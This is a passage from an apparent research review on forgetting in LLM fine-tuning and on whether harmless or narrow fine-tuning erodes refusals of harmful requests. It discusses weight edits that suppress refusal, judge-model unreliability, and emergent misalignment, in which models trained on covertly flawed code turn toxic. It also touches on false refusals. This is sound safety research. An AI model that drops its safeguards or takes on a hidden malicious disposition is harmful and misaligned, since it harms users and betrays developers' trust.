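A fixed penalty for leaving the initial model can conflict with the new task, because the model needs to change on the very examples where the penalty applies. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, replace the fixed reference with one that moves. Their method, Anchored Learning, has three steps:

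1. Train a copy of the initial model by ordinary SFT and freeze it.
2. Start again from the initial model, and compute a target partway between the current model and the frozen copy.
3. Train the current model to match this target on the new examples, then compute a new target and repeat.

If $p_t$ is the current model and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is the frozen copy, the target, or anchor, is

$$q_t(y\mid x)=\frac{p_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\,p_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{Z(x)}$$

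where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\alpha=0.5$, the target averages the two models' log-probabilities. Suppose the initial model would stop after a certain sentence with probability 0.10 and the frozen copy with probability 0.60. The first target is then 0.29, the second is 0.44, and the fifth and last is 0.58.

In the example, if every round reached its target, the model would end up stopping almost as often as the ordinary SFT copy. The method therefore cannot work by choosing a very different end point on the training prompts. The protection must come from how the smaller steps change the model's answers to other prompts, or from rounds that fall short of their targets. Wang, Sun and colleagues' theory limits the size of each step on the training prompts but does not cover other prompts.

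They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with iGSM, a set of artificial school maths problems. The general average covers six tests of knowledge, arithmetic puzzles and programming.

| Training | iGSM | General average |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 18.4% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary SFT | 100.0% | 1.7% |
| SFT with a fixed KL penalty on the new examples | 60.6% | 11.9% |
| SFT at a tenth of the learning rate | 93.0% | 49.6% |
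| Anchored Learning | 93.6% | 53.3% |

A lower learning rate alone provided most of the protection, as the results of Joshi and colleagues would suggest. Anchored Learning added 3.7 points to the general average. Its advantage was larger on IFEval, where the initial model scored 39.8%, the anchored model 36.7% and the model with the lower learning rate 29.2%. The fixed penalty did badly at both learning the new task and preserving existing abilities. Shi and colleagues also gained little from a penalty on the new examples, so two teams with different tasks agree that the new examples are the wrong place to apply one.

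In one example, a model's style caused a wrong answer. The task was to write an equation that makes 78 from 55, 56 and 77. The initial model and the anchored model both tried combinations and found 77 + 56 − 55. The model trained at the lower learning rate defined variables, as the iGSM solutions do, and then wrote a false equation.

The benefit may not last through repeated fine-tuning. After a second round of training, on medical calculations, the anchored model's general average was 44.8%, slightly below the 46.2% of the model trained at the lower rate. The anchored model was still five points ahead on IFEval.

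### Using the initial model alongside the fine-tuned one

Developers who keep the initial model can combine it with the fine-tuned one without further training. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) first have the fine-tuned model answer a question. They then put that answer into the initial model's prompt, with an instruction to treat it as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and the initial model writes the reply.

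Fine-tuning eight models for maths raised their average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 11.3% to 56.0%, but lowered their average on IFEval from 71.3% to 52.7%. The combination scored 53.8% on AIME and 69.8% on IFEval, keeping nearly all of the gain and avoiding nearly all of the loss.

The effect on language was even larger. Fine-tuning three models to estimate nutrients from English meal descriptions cut the rate at which they replied in the user's language from 77.3% to 1.9%. The combination raised it to 73.7%. When a fine-tuned model received its own first answer as context, the rate was 1.3%, so a second attempt at the question does not explain the improvement.

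SFT-as-context protects the style of the answers users see, but the fine-tuned model remains as damaged as before. The method shows that a new skill can pass from one model to the other as text, mostly without the style that came with it. The style that did carry over made answers shorter in one case. On maths problems with formatting instructions, the 7-billion-parameter initial model often returned only the final answer in a box, which broke instructions to include certain words or sections. Its score for following such instructions stayed 7.5 points below its usual level on average, compared with 1.8 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

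A second option is to mix the two models' parameters. If $\theta_0$ are the initial parameters and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the mixed model uses

$$\theta_\alpha=\theta_0+\alpha\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had trained to follow instructions that change during a conversation, such as a request for bullet points that the user later withdraws. A relapse is an answer that still follows a withdrawn instruction, and a successful conversation has no relapses and no broken instructions.

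| Share of the training change kept | IFEval | Relapses | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (initial model) | 72.5% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 70.6% | 15.2% | 41.3% |
| 75% | 68.6% | 12.5% | 39.7% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 9.4% | 37.0% |

The halfway model regained most of what had been lost on IFEval, but it lost the reduction in relapses that the last stage of training was meant to produce. It also completed more conversations successfully than either of the models it came from, so it was not simply a weaker version of the trained model. Different effects of the same training evidently fade at different rates as the parameters move back toward their earlier values.

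This training had lowered the IFEval score by only 6.5 points. It is unknown whether a mixture would also restore the score of a model that had lost 45 points, or how the mixture would affect answer length.

### Costs, model sizes and safety

| Method | Extra cost | Models tested (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructReplay | Twice as many examples per step, and one set of saved answers per model | 3 to 4 |
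| LoRA | None, but less learning | 3 to 4 |
| Rewritten answers | One rewrite of the training data | 3 to 4 |
| Anchored Learning | About 1.5 to 2 times the time and memory of SFT | 1.5 to 7 |
| SFT-as-context | Two models and two answers for every question | Up to 32 |
| Mixed parameters | None after training | 8 |

InstructReplay replays about ten times as many answer tokens as the new facts contain, but the biomedical runs took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model, and developers can reuse the saved answers for other subjects. They also have to choose the replay weight, $\lambda$. On the engineering facts, raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 lowered Qwen3-4B's forgetting only from 1.4 to 1.2 points, and the model learned a quarter less.

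Shi and colleagues fine-tuned for only 300 steps, and nobody has shown that replay works as well on larger models or over longer training. Shi and colleagues did not measure safety behaviour, and the benchmarks that Tang and colleagues, Wang, Sun and colleagues, and Varshney and Yadav used do not cover it either. None of InstructReplay's five categories of replayed prompt is about harmful requests, so the method does little to directly constrain how a model answers them.

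## Whether safety behaviour is lost along with style

Post-training teaches a chat model both to answer fully and to refuse harmful requests. Training on short facts for 300 steps can undo the first habit, and it might undo the second just as easily. Shi and colleagues did not measure refusals, so evidence must come from other experiments, few of which also measured answer length.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

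In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of ordinary instructions. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

After training on Alpaca, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Training on Dolly raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively. Openly harmful training examples raised it more than either dataset. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further, and safety consistently declined more for some kinds of request, such as those about malware or fraud.

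The fine-tuned models still wrote fluent, competent answers and did well on ordinary tasks, so safety can fall without a loss of quality. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets cover many kinds of request, so fine-tuning on them is not narrow in the strict sense.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used narrower data in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*. They trained five chat models on five separate tasks and then asked each model 700 harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of these questions that received a harmful answer.

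| Model | Initial | Database queries | Detecting AI-written text | Shell commands | Chat summaries | Detecting toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 21.3 | 17.9 | 9.6 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

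Yang and colleagues highlight the rise from 11.7% to 21.3% in Mistral and from 2.4% to 4.7% in Qwen, both after training on shell commands, the worst case for each model. Qwen's rate nearly doubled, but the difference is only about 16 answers out of 700. Across all 25 runs, the rate rose in 11, stayed the same in eight and fell in six, mostly by small amounts.

Llama-2 7B's safety barely changed here, although training on Alpaca had weakened it considerably in Qi and colleagues' study. The two studies used different data and judges, and Yang and colleagues used a form of LoRA, while Qi and colleagues trained all the parameters. But LoRA does not always preserve safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that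 harmless data consistently destroys alignment, and that some methods meant to prevent this make it worse. The results for Gemma and Llama-2 in the table are hard to reconcile with the claim that this happens consistently.

The kind of answers used in training seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on questions from Dolly and Alpaca, with either the datasets' answers or the model's own. Training on the model's own answers damaged safety far less. Instruction-following and maths scores also held up better when models replayed their own answers, so refusals and style are alike in at least this respect.

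### Why safety scores of fine-tuned models are unreliable

Fraser and colleagues set out to compare ways of protecting safety, but found they first had to check whether the scores were repeatable. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and counted how many of 440 harmful requests each copy fulfilled. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the Dolly dataset, one copy of Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%.

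Scores also varied when the same model answered the same questions again, usually more after fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model rebuked the user for requesting abuse of foreign students on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another. Still, fine-tuning on the datasets' answers raised the rate of harmful answers in both open models every time. The size of the safety loss is therefore more uncertain than its direction.

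In OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell after fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training. If so, the result is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Very short training answers cause a more basic problem. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small chat models on tasks with answers of very different lengths. They then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions and used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe content, as the main judge. The table shows the percentage of answers it marked unsafe for the version of each model that was most accurate on its new task.

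| Training data | Mean answer length (characters) | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial models) | none | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 339 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 288 | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| True-or-false questions (BoolQ) | 4 | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 1 | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

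(The paper labels these lengths as tokens, but an average of 4.4 for answers that are always "True" or "False" fits only characters.)

After learning to answer science questions with a single letter, the two Qwen models often answered the safety questions that way too. Llama Guard marked many of those letters unsafe, which made the models appear much more dangerous. A Llama model trained on BoolQ similarly replied "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a killing, and Llama Guard marked this unsafe, although the reply would help nobody. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard misclassified a loss of ability as a loss of safety.

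A low rate could also be misleading. After fine-tuning on BoolQ, Qwen3-4B had the lowest rate in its column, at 5.2%. If it was answering harmful requests with "True" or "False", the low rate is not evidence that it recognised them as harmful.

Whether a model appears more or less safe after fine-tuning can depend on the test questions. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B looked clearly safer than the initial model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Harmfulness also generally rose in the first pass or two through the training data and then declined, so researchers who stop early will report a greater loss of safety.

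Judge models' ratings differ even for longer answers. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), three judge models marked about 23%, 16% and 11% of the same answers as unsafe. They agreed more on which models were safer than on how safe each one was, so rates from different studies should not be compared. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) counts an answer as harmful only if it is both unsafe and coherent. It checks the result with a second judge that tests whether the answer carries out the harmful request, a test the reply "FALSE" would fail.

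### Brevity and refusal under the same training

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested how the same fine-tuning affected a style and a safety behaviour. They edited the weights of five chat models directly, so that one copy of each gave shorter answers and another refused less. They then trained the copies by SFT on OpenOrca, a public set of instructions and answers in which they estimate that about 0.1% of the answers are refusals.

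To measure how much of the brevity survived, they compared average answer lengths at three points:

$$\mathcal{P}=\frac{L_{\text{initial}}-L_{\text{after SFT}}}{L_{\text{initial}}-L_{\text{edited}}}$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is 1 if SFT left answers as short as the edit made them, and 0 if they returned to their initial length. The edit shortened Qwen3-14B's answers from 30.8 tokens to 17.1, and SFT lengthened them to 26.8, so $\mathcal{P}$ is 4.0/13.7, or 0.29.

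| Model | Length: initial, edited, after SFT (tokens) | Brevity preserved | Refusals: initial, edited, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82, 53, 53 | 100% | 97%, 8%, 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 170, 85, 70 | 118% | 96%, 1%, 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 130, 76, 64 | 122% | 98%, 4%, 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31, 17, 27 | 29% | 99%, 12%, 86% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 127, 72, 128 | −3% | 60%, 4%, 62% |
| Mean | 108, 61, 69 | 73% | 90%, 6%, 61% |

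The models kept 73% of their installed brevity on average, but this average describes none of them well. The three Llama models kept all of it or became even briefer, while SOLAR lost it completely. Refusals returned fully in SOLAR and partly in the other four models, raising the average refusal rate from 6% to 61%.

Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to what the training data opposed. OpenOrca contains a few refusals, which directly reward refusing, and little that trains a model to write more when asked to be brief. Their control supports the part about refusals, since training the unedited models on the same data raised the average refusal rate slightly, from 90% to 94%. Qi and colleagues had found that general instruction data weakened refusals, but it did not do so here.

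The evidence on brevity is weaker. Glass and colleagues report no matching SFT control for length, so training on OpenOrca alone may have shortened the Llama models' answers. They also measured length only on prompts that asked for a very brief summary. Both behaviours came from weight edits, which may not erode the way trained behaviours do.

Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that everything post-training teaches is equally fragile. In the three Llama models, fine-tuning with the same data and settings preserved the brevity but reversed about half of the suppression of refusals, so a developer who measured only brevity would have missed the change in refusals. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR, it largely or fully reversed both the brevity and the suppression of refusals. Fine-tuning also made refusals more common, whereas people usually worry that it will make them rarer.

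The refusals came back although SFT had reversed less than 1% of the weight edit, so they evidently came from a different mechanism. As in the repairs of lost style, the models probably still had the capacity for the behaviour when it was absent from their answers.

In a separate experiment, Glass and colleagues trained the edited models with RLHF on conversation prompts. The refusal rate stayed at 7% and answers stayed short. The reward model scored harmful answers low, but few prompts were harmful, so the training seldom pushed the models towards refusing. The data and settings differed from those used for SFT, so this result does not show that RLHF is gentler than SFT.

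### Emergent misalignment

A model can also become unsafe by learning something new. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment on emergent misalignment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

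Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the user requested it for teaching. If narrow training on any code eroded alignment, training on secure code should have eroded it too. The difference apparently came from what the flawed answers implied about the assistant writing them. A programmer who secretly adds flaws to a client's code is acting badly, unlike one who writes them for a security class.

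A model that has only lost the habit of refusing will answer harmful requests, but there is no reason to expect harmful content in its answers to innocent questions. A model that has learned a bad disposition may produce harmful content even then. Testing only with harmful requests therefore cannot distinguish the two.

It is not settled whether emergent misalignment is a loss of safety behaviour or a learned tendency to act badly. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes it as a loss in its subtitle, "How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs". Both could happen in one model, since learning to act badly would presumably weaken refusals. But short answers about energy or biomedicine contain little that suggests a malicious assistant, so emergent misalignment is a poor guide to what happened to SmolLM3.

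### Thin layer or opposing pressure

One interpretation of these results is that alignment training only shallowly changes what a model learned in pretraining, and almost any further training weakens those changes. Elasticity is a formal version of this idea. Two findings by Qi and colleagues support it. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, and fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data largely removed the effects of safety training that had used vastly more data. Adding safety examples to Alpaca only partly prevented the damage. With 500 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without any and 5.5% before fine-tuning.

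Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, suggest why the layer might be thin. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of replies. A base model trained to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal learned to do so within about 100 steps, and it learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as fast. A refusal of this kind may be little more than a stock phrase that hardly depends on the request's content.

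To see how long such refusals last, they trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful requests. The safe answers were either stock refusals or replies that explained what was wrong with the specific request. They then trained the models again on 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after this second round.

| Model | Stock refusals | Explained replies |
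|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 to 74.8 | 28.8 to 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 to 86.5 | 10.5 to 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 to 79.8 | 35.1 to 60.6 |

Models trained on explained replies ended up safer in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues describe this as better retention, but only Llama-3-8B clearly lost less safety with explained replies (26 percentage points, compared with 38 for stock refusals). Mistral lost about 60 points either way, and Qwen lost slightly more with explained replies, though it started out safer with them. The losses were large in every case, which fits the idea of a thin layer. However, these were base models trained on 1,000 safety examples each, which is far less safety training than a commercial chat model receives.

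On the other reading, how well each behaviour lasts depends on how hard the new data push against it. The best evidence is the experiment by Glass and colleagues, in which refusals rose when the data rewarded them, even slightly, and stayed suppressed where the push was weaker. The controls for emergent misalignment fit this reading too, since nearly identical code had different effects depending on what it implied. Gemma and Llama-2 also showed no change after most of the narrow tasks, which should have removed the thin layer if any further training could remove it.

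This account does not easily explain why harmless training data would weaken refusals. Alpaca, for example, does not teach models to help criminals. One possible reason is that nearly all of its examples comply with the request, and each one makes the model slightly more likely to begin its response by complying. Some of that change would carry over to harmful requests because they use the same chat markers. But this explanation would be circular if "pressure" came to mean whatever caused a loss. To test it, researchers would have to vary the pressure themselves, for instance by changing the share of refusals in otherwise identical training data. Glass and colleagues say this experiment is still needed.

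The two interpretations are partly compatible. A behaviour could be shallow, meaning that a little training against it would remove it, and still survive training that doesn't work against it. The interpretations differ most on fine-tuning with data unrelated to safety, where results are mixed and unstable scores make small losses hard to tell from noise.

### Measuring length and safety together

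None of these studies measures both how much ordinary answers shrank and how often the models stopped refusing in the same narrowly fine-tuned models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues come closest. Their training answers ranged from one character to several hundred, and they measured safety after training on each kind. But the datasets also differed in subject and size, and the one-letter results mostly reflect a fault in the judge. Without those results, their table shows no consistent relation between training answer length and harmfulness.

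Glass and colleagues measured answer length and refusals, but in separate copies of each model. Zhang and colleagues say their comparison cannot separate the effect of longer safety answers from the effect of answers tied more closely to the request.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) isolates the effect of answer length, though in safety training and not in later fine-tuning. It measures false refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request that sounds dangerous. Models trained on safety answers that gave only reasons, averaging 361 characters, made fewer false refusals than models trained on bare refusal statements averaging 89 characters. Cutting the reasons to a single sentence, averaging 98 characters, made only small, inconsistent differences. Answers that combined a refusal statement with reasons were the longest, at 457 characters, yet models trained on them behaved more like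 those trained on bare statements. The wording of the safety answers therefore affected false refusals more than their length did.

Shi and colleagues' models would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could give the initial and fine-tuned versions the same harmful requests and record the length, coherence and content of each reply. Length alone would not be enough, because a refusal, dangerous advice and an irrelevant biomedical fact could all be eight words long, and only the dangerous advice would show a loss of safety. Teaching the same facts with longer answers would then show whether brevity itself affects refusals.
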